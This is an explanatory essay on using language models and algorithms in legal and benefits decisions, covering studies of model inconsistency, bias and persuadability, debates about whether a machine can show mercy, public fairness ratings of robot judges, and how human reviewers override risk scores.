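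Hu and colleagues count a case as inconsistent if the sentence changed when an irrelevant detail did. At temperature 0, this happened in more than 15% of cases on average across 15 models. Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the detail, because Hu and colleagues note that models can give varying answers to an identical file even at temperature 0. Their measure doesn't separate this variation from the effect of the detail.

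Their evidence of bias avoids this problem, because random variation would not repeatedly push sentences in the same direction. In 14 of the 15 models, more details had a statistically significant effect than chance would explain. Where the defendant's sex had a significant effect, women generally got shorter sentences. Where household registration had a significant effect, people registered in rural areas tended to get longer sentences. Researchers have found both patterns in human courts.

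Models that were more inconsistent also showed fewer biases. When Hu and colleagues raised the temperature to 1, the models' sentences varied more and the number of significant biases fell. Random variation makes bias harder to detect, so this doesn't show that the models became fairer. An agency that makes its model more consistent may find biases that were already there.

Most of the models were small or mid-sized and did not reason before answering. Their sentences differed from the court's by more than five years on average, so their results are weak evidence about any system a court would seriously consider using.

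A skilled advocate is a more complicated influence, because judges are supposed to listen to arguments. Suttle and Lillis had four models write arguments for both sides of their 15 appeals and 20 model set-ups act as the judge. They assigned the advocates to the two sides at random. If only the merits mattered, each advocate would win about half the time, so they measured *persuadability* as the distance from 50%:

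persuadability = |wins of advocate 1 − wins of advocate 2| / (2 × number of trials)

A judge scores 50 / 200 = 0.25 if one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials against a rival. In the most unequal pairing, the stronger advocate won about 67% of trials with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 73% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 90% with the non-reasoning version of DeepSeek 3.1.

Part of this may be good judging, since the better advocate may have raised a legal point that the other missed. Suttle and Lillis tested this by having a model argue against a copy of itself that had not seen the arguments from the real case. The informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though usually by small margins. So legal content has some effect, but it is unclear how much of a strong advocate's advantage comes from content rather than style. Two claimants with equally good cases could still get different results because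 one could afford better help, just as asylum applicants who had lawyers fared better before human judges.

A model can be hard to persuade and still judge badly. GPT-5 nano, at its lowest reasoning setting, gave the better advocate only a small advantage, but it changed the winner in 58% of trials when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. The better advocate probably gained little because the model couldn't distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

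Swapping the order changed the winner in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 18% with Sonnet 4.5. Suttle and Lillis conclude that order had a substantial effect on almost every model, because these figures are higher than the rates at which the models departed from their usual answers. A fairer comparison is with how often two runs of the same case differ. That would be about 8–15% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its 11% may be ordinary variation between runs. For Sonnet 4.5 at the same reasoning setting it would be about 3–6%, and the order of the parties is a much better explanation for its 18%. (The comparison is rough, because the repeated runs contained no arguments.)

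They also tested what happens when somebody objects to a decision. Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, first decided a case without arguments. It changed its answer 11% of the time when it saw the case afresh with an argument for the other side, and 55% of the time when the same argument came as a reply to its decision. For GPT-5.1, the rate fell slightly, from 17% to 11%. If an agency handled complaints by letting claimants reply to a model like Sonnet 4.5, those who replied would do much better than equally deserving people who accepted the first decision.

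### Choosing the model

The largest difference in these studies is between models. Rizner, who works for the legal technology company Filevine, describes a company working paper in which five models gave 158,388 pieces of advice about breaking a contract. In each case, a party had received a more profitable offer and could fully compensate the other side for the breach. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%.

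All the models correctly calculated when breaking the contract would be profitable, so bad arithmetic doesn't explain the gap. They may have learned different views about whether a contract is a promise to keep or an option to perform or pay. If one business had asked GPT-5 and another with an identical contract had asked Opus 4.1, they would have received opposite advice 96% of the time.

That is extreme level noise, with one adviser almost always stricter than the other. The study is limited as evidence about adjudication because the models were advising a party, not deciding a dispute, and because people can reasonably disagree about whether it is wrong to break a contract if you pay for the damage. Good models should agree much more often where a rule settles the outcome, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did when both followed the law every time in the car accident case.

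Changing the prompt did not make the models' recommendations consistent. An instruction to act as the client's attorney raised Opus 4.1's rate of recommending breach by 24 points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21 points and left GPT-5's at 100%. An agency that has adjusted its instructions for one model therefore can't assume they will have the same effect on another.

An agency also cannot always keep the model it has tested. Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis ran their follow-up experiments, so they switched to Gemini 3.1 Pro and repeated the original trials to make the comparison valid. An agency whose model was withdrawn would similarly have to rerun a sample of old claims on the replacement. Otherwise, an applicant in May might lose where an identical applicant in April had won, even though the law had not changed.

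### Compared with whom?

Defenders of LLMs can reply that people vary at least as much. Two candidates in the Polish exam for early-career judges would have chosen different types of punishment about 61% of the time. Suttle and Lillis chose their appeals because the judges had disagreed, so it would be odd to expect every model to find one obvious answer.

A model can be closer to ordinary opinion than most people are without always matching the majority. Purushothama and colleagues calculate that GPT-4's probabilities, read in the most favourable way, would have predicted the majority's view in 83% of the insurance cases. They consider an error rate of one in six too high for a court. But if 70% of people think a policy covers a loss, a person picked at random disagrees with the majority 30% of the time, so a model that is wrong one time in six would do better than that person where opinion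 is that divided. The comparison is fair only if the model isn't mostly wrong on questions that people find easy.

The best evidence for the defence comes from a task with known answers. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, took signed contracts, hid a clause and asked readers how a dispute under that clause should end. In one case, a rapper cancels a concert after a fall, and readers decide whether his agency still gets its commission. They can't see the clause that entitles the agency to it, but other parts of the contract contain clues.

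Laypeople found the right answer about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time, and the models 88% of the time. Models with different training and prompts kept giving the same answer. Arbel and Hoffman got similar results when they extended the test to more than 100 other contracts. Models can thus be consistent and accurate when the document contains enough evidence of the answer.

This doesn't contradict the studies that found instability, because a hidden clause has one correct reading, while a split appeal or a ranking of homeless households may not. Arbel and Hoffman accept that their test provides little evidence about disputes in which the parties never agreed or the court has to make a moral judgment. Deciding whether there is "good cause" for a late claim often requires such a judgment.

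### One mistake for everyone

If an agency uses the same version of one model with the same prompt for every claimant, it removes differences between decision-makers, because there is only one. Variation between runs remains, and so does any error the model makes every time.

Suppose 1,000 people file late because they were in hospital, and the agency ought to pay them all. In an office of human officials, each claimant has a separate 30% chance of a wrongful refusal. The office will wrongly refuse about 300 people, and nearly always between 270 and 330. Now suppose the agency uses a model instead, and there is a 30% chance that it misreads "good cause" and refuses every hospital patient. The expected number of wrongful refusals is still 300, but the actual number will be either 0 or 1,000.

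Appeals make the difference larger. If a second official with the same error rate reviews the 300 refusals, about 90 people will still be wrongly refused. If the same model reviews the 1,000 files again, it will refuse all of them again.

A different model may be a better check, but models trained on much the same text can share mistakes. The agreement that Arbel and Hoffman found means that a second model may add less than a second person would. Their models were almost perfect when the hidden clause was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something unusual, which was still better than any group of people in the study. If models make similar errors in benefit cases, the errors will fall mostly on people with unusual circumstances, whom exceptions are meant to help.

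When an error is uniform, as it was with Robodebt's averaging formula, an agency that discovers it can trace everyone affected, but no disagreement between officials will alert the agency to it.

### When discretion comes back

With a coded rule, the clerk decides only what to type in. Whether an LLM changes that depends on the question and how the agency sets up the system.

Using a language model brings back little discretion if the law settles the case, the model is capable enough to apply it, and the agency fixes the model, the prompt and the form of the file. For example, if the statute lists hospital stays of at least three days as a ground for an extension, a good model should accept nearly every claim with a valid discharge letter and reject nearly every claim without one. Agencies would still need to check this, but no study described here suggests that today's better models give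 very inconsistent answers to such questions.

Discretion returns when the rules leave a question open. If neither the statute nor the prompt settles whether caring for a sick neighbour is good cause for filing late, the model's output will. A small model may decide almost at random, while a large one may apply a stable policy that nobody chose and that changes when the agency buys a different model. The JusticeAxis results suggest that capable models can often match courts when the law requires weighing circumstances, but the results don't show that an agency can leave its policy to a model.

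People who control the prompt also gain discretion. The official who writes it can make the model stricter or more lenient for everyone. A clerk who can edit it can do the same for one person, which Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping".

A clerk can influence the outcome without changing the wording. Suppose the model grants a borderline claim in 30% of runs. A clerk who likes the claimant can run the file up to three times and stop at the first grant, which gives a 66% chance of success, or 83% with up to five runs. A colleague with no sympathy for the next claimant runs an identical file once, and the model probably refuses the claim. If the agency saves only the final answer, both files will contain a well-argued decision, and neither will show that the clerks treated the claimants differently.

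## Can a machine be merciful, and would people accept its decision?

Suppose a language model accepts the late claim of the sick woman who had no good excuse for the delay but would lose her flat without the money, and writes her a kind letter. An official who did this out of concern for her would be showing mercy. Whether the model is doing the same depends on whether a machine can produce lenient outcomes, whether it can produce them for the right reasons, and whether leniency counts as mercy when no person made the decision.

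A machine can produce lenient outcomes. A program that accepted every tenth late claim would do so, and the models that Katz and Zamir tested put the legal rule aside when instructed to decide by what was just. The dispute is about the reasons for the leniency and the absence of a person making the decision, and legal scholars have mostly discussed it with courts in mind.

### Judging the decision instead of the judge

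Eugene Volokh argues in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019) that we should assess a machine by its results, not by how it reaches them. He proposes a contest in which ten ordinary judges and a program might write opinions on the same ten cases for a panel of experts, who would not know who wrote which. Volokh would consider the program good enough to be a judge if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge's did.

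The panel can also look for compassion. Volokh accepts that a machine may be unable to feel compassion. But if people want compassionate judgments more than compassionate judges, a machine that wins the contest can supply them, just as a translation program could produce moving poetry without feeling emotion.

The opinions in this contest need not reveal why the program decided as it did. Volokh's program would look for the result it can defend most persuasively, then write the defence. He thinks human judges often do much the same, reacting to a case first and finding the explanation afterwards.

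An unfair program could win this contest. Suppose two claimants have identical files, and the arguments for accepting and refusing are about equally good. The program accepts one claim, refuses the other, and writes an excellent opinion for each. A panel that reads one opinion at a time may find both persuasive. The unfairness appears only when somebody compares the two cases, so the contest would have to include matching pairs. Volokh suggests a similar check for prejudice, in which testers change a witness's race or sex and ask the program to explain any difference in the result.

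Ten cases would also be too few. A program that makes an appalling decision in one case out of 20 has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of deciding ten cases without making one. Volokh's number is only an illustration, though, and a real contest could use thousands of cases, including many unusual ones.

The panel would still have to decide what compassion should respond to. Volokh considers it a prejudice when human judges favour people with sympathetic but legally irrelevant life stories. Someone who believes in mercy may think some of those stories ought to count. The contest can measure how well a program meets the panel's standard, but it can't settle that disagreement.

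### A judge who could be the defendant

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that a judge should not only reach good results but also be someone who could one day be in the defendant's position. They call this role-reversibility. In their view, it gives judging a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule, with people judging one another. Their main example is the criminal jury. On this principle, the legal system will not be ready for robot judges until it also has robot defendants.

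A program that won Volokh's contest would still not meet this demand, since it can write a superb opinion about prison without ever being at risk of going there. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that some decisions should stay with humans even if machines become better at them by every utilitarian measure. They write that role-reversibility "facilitates mercy", which they consider impossible to automate even in principle.

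If role-reversibility only makes mercy easier, a judge without it could still be merciful, though with more difficulty. To conclude that such a judge can't be merciful, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez need a further premise, that only someone who might need mercy can show it. Seneca, one of the philosophers they draw on, fits poorly with that premise, because he recommended mercy to an emperor who answered to no court.

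According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Brennan-Marquez argued in a February 2026 lecture that the merciful side of judgment will be "far harder to automate" than justice, because mercy is undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it. This claim is more cautious than his earlier one, but the wording is the law school's and he may not have changed his mind. The argument works better against coded rules than against a language model, which can respond to a letter that no rule mentions.

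Human judges don't fully meet the ideal either. A judge is subject to the criminal law like everyone else, but with a judge's salary and pension is unlikely ever to need unemployment benefit. Being subject to punishment also doesn't reliably make people merciful. The federal judges surveyed in 1981 could all have been imprisoned if they had committed crimes, and they still disagreed widely about the same cases.

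Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, makes a more basic objection. He thinks role-reversibility matters because it serves other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve differently. For example, legislators have a reason not to approve cruel instructions for a machine if they could be judged under those instructions themselves. But they will never face the particular defendant, so any fellow feeling with him is lost. Anyone who values that feeling only because it leads to better decisions can accept a substitute, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can't, because they think it matters in itself that the person who judges could also be judged.

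Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, argue that automation can make people freer and more equal because it reduces human domination and hierarchy. Their argument has some force against mercy, since a claimant who depends on an official's mercy has reason to flatter him, hide her anger and answer his intrusive questions. She has nobody to please when a program checks a date. But people still design and run the program. The people pursued under Robodebt were at the mercy of officials they had never met, so automation frees claimants from the official at the desk more clearly than from the government.

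### A correct prediction without a reason

Ebrahimi Afrouzi doubts the argument from role-reversibility but opposes AI judges for another reason. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), he imagines two creatures that can predict every human judge's rulings word for word. A Martian calculates the movements of all the particles in the universe, while a "syntax monster" uses patterns of words in earlier documents. People appoint both as judges.

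If the Martian or the monster rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, Tom may ask why. The Martian can say only that the particles were arranged in such a way that a human judge would have ordered payment. The monster can offer only word patterns. Neither answer gives Tom a justification for why he ought to pay, not even a poor one such as a bad human judge might give.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks every AI judge that works from statistical correlations has this defect, however accurate it is. He has no such objection to the monster forecasting markets, because a forecast doesn't need to be justified in this way. In the benefit case, a model might accept the woman's claim because similar claims were usually accepted. A kind official might have accepted it too, but because of her illness.

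Ebrahimi Afrouzi's opponents can reply that the Martian could also explain a human judge's ruling by the particles in her brain, and this wouldn't show that she had no reasons. He agrees that human rulings have causes as well as reasons. The monster has no reasons because he stipulates that it can do nothing except predict words. The dispute is over whether real systems are equally limited. If Tom asks a language model why he should pay, it will probably cite the contract, not word frequencies. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could answer that this explanation is just another prediction and may have had nothing to do with the ruling.

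An agency can test part of this by removing the illness from the woman's file and seeing whether the decision changes. Passing shows that the system responds to the right fact, but not that it sees the illness as a reason for mercy, just as a smoke alarm responds to smoke without thinking that fires are bad. Passing may be enough if the agency only wants the right people to be spared, but no test result will satisfy Tom if he is entitled to an answer from someone who holds the reasons.

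The objection hardly applies to coded rules. If legislators decide that hospital patients need more time and a program grants it, the legislators have supplied the reason, and claimants can look it up. Ebrahimi Afrouzi limits his argument to systems that learn from data. The argument is strongest where nobody has decided in advance what should count, which is also where people most often ask for mercy.

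### Whose mercy is it?

Someone who sets up a monthly payment to a food bank is generous, even though a computer makes each transfer. Similarly, if officials are concerned about people who are about to lose their homes, and so instruct their software to accept late claims from them, the mercy is the officials'. The software can carry out the instruction without having feelings, and it will probably apply it more evenly than a group of clerks would.

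This works for situations the officials thought of. For others, they could rely on someone else's judgment, as a donor does when he gives a friend money to pass on to whoever needs it. The friend may notice someone the donor would have missed, and care about her. An agency that tells a language model to "be merciful where appropriate" is asking for the same thing, but it has no good evidence that the model cares about anyone. When the model accepts a claim that nobody foresaw, the officials who wrote the instruction don't know the claimant exists. She has received leniency and, at most, the officials' general goodwill towards people in trouble.

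She still keeps her flat, and she would hardly prefer a caring official who refused her. But she misses having someone look at her situation and decide to help. Some philosophers would say that a criminal court couldn't have given her that anyway. According to *Mercy in Context*, Ross Harrison, Kathleen Dean Moore and H. R. T. Roberts hold that criminal institutions can't show mercy without contradicting the logic of criminal justice. If they are right, a robot judge in a criminal court is no less able to show mercy than a human one.

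### From equitable to codified justice

In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice*, Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman (2019) focus more on how automated courts would change what people expect of justice than on whether a machine's mercy is genuine. They distinguish "equitable justice", which relies on moral judgment in the individual case, from "codified justice", which favours standardisation over discretion. Automated courts would be efficient and would look impartial. As people got used to these courts, they would value standardisation more, making further courts easier to automate. The Dutch student grant system became more standardised in a similar way.

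One of their doubts is now partly out of date. In a passage that Volokh quotes, they called it "an open question" whether programmers could code an equitable correction for a rule that gives an unjust result. Programmers no longer have to code each correction, and the best models in JusticeAxis usually came close to the courts' decisions without such coding.

That doesn't answer their prediction about values. An agency whose model can weigh circumstances may still set it to apply the deadline strictly, because strict decisions are easier to check and defend. If the prediction is right, it also undermines Volokh's contest. Experts who have spent years reading standardised decisions may come to prefer them, in which case a rigid program would win.

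Volokh suggests holding the contest again every three years, partly so that the choice of program can reflect changing attitudes. But this would only make the courts follow opinion, whether or not opinion had improved. He also admits that relying on AI judges might leave fewer people who know the law well enough to sit on the panel.

Codified justice can prevent some discrimination. If Florida's officers had recorded every driver's true speed, nobody would have received a discount, so minority drivers could not have received fewer than white drivers. Re and Solow-Niederman recognise this kind of benefit, and suggest that judges' robes and long opinions may hide arbitrariness and discrimination. Whether the shift they predict would be harmful depends largely on how people used the discretion it removed.

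### How fair do people find a robot judge?

Chen and colleagues tested public attitudes in two experiments. In September 2020, they recruited 1,710 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, race and politics. Each participant read one of three stories about a man called John Smith:

- He wants a refund for a $2,500 camera because he thinks the lens is smudged.
- He asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car.
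- He asks for a lighter sentence after pleading guilty to manslaughter. He had waved a gun during a bank robbery, and the teller died of a heart attack.

John loses in every story. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. In a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer, which transcribed his words. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor mattered. The stories presented both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

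On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair on average when an algorithm decided. A hearing and an interpretable decision each raised the rating by about 0.3 points. In March 2021, a second experiment with 5,086 people used only the bail story. The gap was 0.58 points. A hearing and an interpretable decision again added about 0.3 points each.

In the second experiment, participants rated an algorithm that offered a hearing and an interpretable decision about as fair as a human who offered neither. Chen and colleagues therefore propose "algorithmic offsetting", which means giving people more procedural protection when an algorithm decides their case, to make up for the absence of a human.

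That comparison flatters the algorithm, because human judges can hold hearings too. The published regression results for the second experiment imply these average ratings:

| | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Hearing | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Not interpretable | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Interpretable | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |

When both decision-makers offer the same procedure, the gap does not shrink, and its slight growth could be due to chance. Offsetting is therefore a good argument for an algorithm only where the realistic alternative is a human who reads a file and explains little. Many benefits applicants already get that kind of decision.

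The preference for humans is also fairly mild. In the second experiment, the type of decision-maker and the presence of a hearing together explained only about 3% of the variation in ratings.

Chen and colleagues asked participants other questions to find out what caused the gap. They estimate that beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of it, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, and beliefs about whether the decision-maker understood John's perspective for 12%. Whether John felt he had a chance to put his case accounted for 2%. If these figures are right, evidence of accuracy would improve an AI judge's reputation more than a sympathetic manner would. But the method assumes that nothing other than trust in legal authorities affects both these beliefs and the fairness ratings. The researchers call this a strong assumption that they can't verify.

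### Would people accept leniency from a machine?

These experiments can't answer that question because John never gets any leniency. The manslaughter story comes closest, since he asks for a lighter sentence and gets the maximum of 15 years. If people object especially to a machine refusing mercy, the gap should be widest there. The first experiment's results imply a gap of 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the sentence.

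The differences are small enough to be chance, although they fall in the order a defender of human judges would have predicted. Chen and colleagues correctly conclude that there is no evidence of a larger gap in sentencing, but the experiment was too small to rule one out. If the gap really were 0.2 points wider for sentencing than for refunds, an experiment of this size would usually not detect the difference.

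Leniency could make people more or less willing to accept a machine's decision. Someone who hears that a human judge spared an offender may suspect favouritism, and might trust the same decision more from a machine. A victim might feel that a machine has no right to forgive anyone. An experiment could test this by varying both the decision-maker and the outcome, and by telling some participants about another offender in the same position who was not spared. Participants would have to imagine themselves as the victim or as that other offender, because the offender who was spared is the least likely to complain.

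Attitudes may also have changed since 2021, when few people had used a chatbot. Volokh points out that Americans' approval of in vitro fertilisation rose from 26% in 1969 to 60% in 1978. Robot judges may not gain acceptance as easily, because parents can see that they have a healthy baby, but a defendant often can't tell whether his sentence was right.

People can also accept a procedure that is unfair. In these stories, a hearing made the procedure seem fairer even though John still lost. An agency could exploit this by offering hearings that never change a decision. Lon Fuller, whose legal theory Chen and colleagues discuss, thought that adjudication depends on giving people a meaningful chance to present evidence and arguments. An agency that uses a language model can check whether its hearings give people that chance by running the same files through the model with and without what the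 claimants said.

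## Does human review make automated decisions more lenient?

People often propose letting software decide the ordinary cases and having a person make the exceptions. In November 2026 Joymalya Bagchi, a judge of India's Supreme Court, suggested AI divorce courts, open day and night, for couples who both want to separate. The New Indian Express' *Round-the-clock justice* backed the idea because it would save judges' time for matters that need "human conscience". In the same month Lord Sales, deputy president of the UK Supreme Court, suggested that an AI might decide some cases first, subject to review by a human court. Lord Sales named welfare claims as one possible field but thought serious criminal cases were "a very different matter", according to Hilborne's *Sales* (2026).

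Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) reports that under their October 2026 position statement, judges in England and Wales must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, not only the exceptions.

A reviewer who is free to depart from a recommendation can make the result harsher as well as more lenient, and judges in Kentucky often made it harsher. People who favour either arrangement usually expect the reviewer to notice what the machine missed and soften results that are too harsh.

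### What a person can add

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, gives the main philosophical argument for human review. He uses "individual justice" for the idea that officials should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve this idea. A scoring model can't, because it works by generalising. Even if it uses 500 facts about a claimant, it treats her as one of the people who share them. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, similarly objects that predictive algorithms in courts get their authority from knowledge of populations, while the law has traditionally relied on careful evaluation of the individual.

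Human officials generalise too. A clerk who trusts a hospital letter because such letters are usually genuine is relying on other cases. But she can also find out more about this claimant, for example by telephoning the ward. A score can't do that, and neither can a language model that sees only the file.

Individual justice also conflicts with consistency. An official who judged the woman's case without comparing it to any other would not know whether they had rejected the same excuse from someone else last week. For the next claimant to get the same exception, somebody has to compare the cases afterwards.

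The larger problem is that reviewers often see only what the system shows them. Suppose the screen shows "3 days late, medical document attached, recommendation: refuse". A reviewer who reads only this will not learn that the woman was in hospital, which is the best reason for an exception.

As with Dutch tax returns, the software may also control which cases reach a person. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 late claimants have a good cause, and the software sends the claims it finds unusual to an official and refuses the rest. It sends her 30 of the 50, and she accepts 24. That is 80% of the claimants with good cause whose cases she saw, but only 48% of all those with good cause. Of the 26 wrongly refused, 20 never reached her, so even a perfect official would have accepted only six more.

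### Leniency that judges declined to give

Most of the evidence on how judges use their power to override a system comes from studies of statistical scores that predate language models and estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date.

In 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score across the state to identify people convicted of drug, theft and fraud offences who could safely avoid prison. Judges were free to ignore it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied how sentencing changed after courts adopted the score, and found that judges responded to it but that their discretion greatly affected the outcome. They reported in the paper's 2019 version that people with low scores got shorter sentences and people with high scores got longer ones.

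The state had told judges that the score was meant to reduce the prison population. But *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard School of Public Health, 2021), which summarises a talk by Stevenson, reports no net reduction in incarceration and no detectable benefit to public safety. Judges had become more lenient towards some defendants and less lenient towards others. If 100 people each serve three months less and another 100 each serve three months more, the prison is as full as before.

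Young people reoffend more often, so the score rated them as high-risk, but judges were systematically more lenient with them than the score implied. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for less blame. The judges were therefore adding a reason that the score left out, and a researcher who assessed them only on how well they predicted reoffending would record this as a mistake. The judges could also have stated the reason openly and applied it to the next young defendant. But that means the exception didn't need a human reviewer, because the designers could have written youth into the recommendation as a ground for leniency.

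Race is harder to defend as a reason. The summary of the talk reports racial disparities both in the Virginia scores and in how judges applied them, so the problem remained whether judges followed the scores or departed from them. Judges also appeared to rely on the scores less over time.

A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants before trial without money bail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) compare the actual results with what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation. Releases in this group rose by 4 percentage points, but full adherence would have raised them by 37. Judges used their discretion to withhold roughly nine-tenths of the additional leniency the law recommended.

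These results show that an agency can't assume that adding a human reviewer will make its decisions more lenient. They don't show that people are generally harsher than formulas. The Kentucky recommendations were lenient because the legislature wanted fewer people in jail, and a legislature with the opposite aim could have produced harsh recommendations that judges softened.

### Cover for the judge

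The economist Alex Albright studied the same Kentucky reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. The two are usually introduced together, but Kentucky had assessed defendants' risk since 1976, as the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* explains. The 2011 reform added an explicit recommendation of lenient bail (no money required) for defendants whose scores were on the lower-risk side of a cut-off.

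Albright compared cases on either side of the cut-off, before and after the reform. Suppose judges originally gave lenient bail to 30% of defendants just below the cut-off and 20% of those just above it, and these rates rose to 48% and 23% after the reform. The group above the cut-off got no lenient recommendation, so its 3-point increase is an estimate of how much the other group's rate would have risen anyway. That rate rose by 18 points, so the estimated effect of the recommendation is 15 points, or half of the original 30%.

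Those numbers are invented, but Albright's slides on the results also show a 50% increase. This is compatible with the small overall rise in releases. A 50% increase from a low starting rate can be only a few percentage points, and some of the defendants whom judges spared money bail might have paid it and been released anyway.

Her explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. In a simplified version of her model, a judge gives lenient bail if

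p × c < d

where p is the chance that the defendant will commit misconduct before trial, c is the cost to the judge if he does, and d is the cost of being too strict. If d is 1 and c is 5, she will be lenient whenever p is below 20%. Now suppose that a recommendation lets her say she followed the guidelines, which lowers c to 4. Her limit rises to 25%. A defendant with a 22% risk gets lenient bail that he would not have got before, although nobody has learned anything new about him and the judge feels no more compassion for him.

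Leniency that comes from avoiding blame is not mercy, and the same motive could make officials harsher in other cases. If the software recommends refusing a late claim, an official who pays it takes the blame if an auditor later objects. If she follows the recommendation and refuses wrongly, the claimant may never appeal. She would then need a stronger case for paying than she would without the recommendation. This extrapolates from Albright's experiment, which covers only lenient recommendations, but it suggests that the system's default may matter more than the reviewer's right to change it.

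techyes' *Pretrial risk assessment algorithms research* (2024) gives a second-hand account of research by the sociologist Sino Esthappan that fits this explanation. Judges often deferred to the scores when they thought a charge resulted from poverty or addiction, because they saw little danger to their own reputations if they turned out to be wrong.

Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Her earlier paper on the reform, *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), concluded that racial disparities in bail had grown. Judges in counties with a larger share of white residents had also responded more to the new policy. As with Florida's speeding tickets, a group can fare worse because the lenient decision-makers mostly work elsewhere.

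A disparity can grow even when every group is treated more leniently. If judges gave lenient bail to 30% of both white and Black defendants before a reform, then to 50% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants with the same risk scores, both groups would have gained, but a 10-point gap unrelated to risk would have opened between them. The judges' power to make exceptions would have caused the gap, since following the recommendations every time would have treated people with the same score alike.

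### Following advice selectively

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence suggests it is wrong. In *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc urge researchers to take such biases seriously when governments adopt algorithms. They also ran three experiments on the subject, which found a different problem from the one many people fear.

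Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that contradicted it. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the experiment found no special deference to machines. Participants may still have deferred too much to advice in general.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this *selective adherence*. A reviewer who behaves this way might override a harsh recommendation for one claimant and accept the same recommendation for another, with a sensible enough reason each time that neither decision would look wrong on its own.

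In the third experiment, the researchers repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits affair, and they suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. But participants in the earlier experiments were ordinary citizens, so the results may differ because civil servants behave differently, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

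### How review becomes routine approval

Time is the most obvious obstacle to careful review. Suppose an official has 60 draft decisions to check in a seven-hour day. Approving a draft takes three minutes, and departing from one takes 30 because she has to read the whole file and write her own reasons. Approving everything would take three hours. Each departure adds 27 minutes, so she can manage eight at most. If 15 claimants deserve an exception, at least seven won't get it that day. In effect, she has an override budget, like the St. Louis caseworkers in Pokharel and colleagues' model, although nobody set hers deliberately.

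Three minutes would not be unusual in some courts. According to the account of Esthappan's research, pretrial hearings often lasted less than five minutes, and judges used risk scores partly to save time.

Deference can also be reasonable. Suppose the system decides 98% of claims correctly, the official decides 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 claims, she will disagree with 98 of the system's correct decisions and 18 of its wrong ones, so the system is right in 84% of their disagreements. An official who notices this will learn to distrust her own objections. She will make fewer mistakes if she approves every decision the system makes, but then her review changes no outcomes.

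The calculation changes for claims that the system handles badly. Suppose that among 100 people with unusual circumstances, the system is right only 60% of the time while she is still right 90% of the time. She will disagree with 6 correct decisions and 36 wrong ones, so she should usually trust herself when they disagree. But she can't tell from an average accuracy of 98% which kind of claim she is reviewing, and the habit she learned from ordinary claims will lead her to make mistakes on unusual ones.

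According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, Lord Sales also warned that automation bias becomes more dangerous as AI becomes more reliable, because people accept the machine's answers when it is usually right. He thought the human supervisor could gradually become a rubber stamp.

Judges may find it harder to depart from a language model's draft judgment than from a risk score. A judge who sees a score still has to write her own reasons, but a draft already contains reasons, which she has to answer if she wants to reach a different result. Rozenberg's *Intelligence v Independence* reports that Dame Victoria Sharp, then one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, raised the concern in a June 2026 lecture that an attractive formulation by an AI can narrow a judge's own analysis. A draft does have one advantage over a bare score, which is that a reviewer can check its statements against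 the file.

A reviewer will find a false citation more easily than an omission. CNews' *В Великобритании идут десятки судов с выдуманными нейросетями законами и показаниями свидетелей* (2026) mentions a Russian case in which an AI system cited paragraph 15 of a ruling that had only 14 paragraphs. Anyone who opened the ruling could see the mistake. But leniency often depends on facts such as a claimant's illness. If a draft leaves out a landlord's note about the illness, every sentence in it may be true, and nothing on the page will prompt the reviewer to look for the note.

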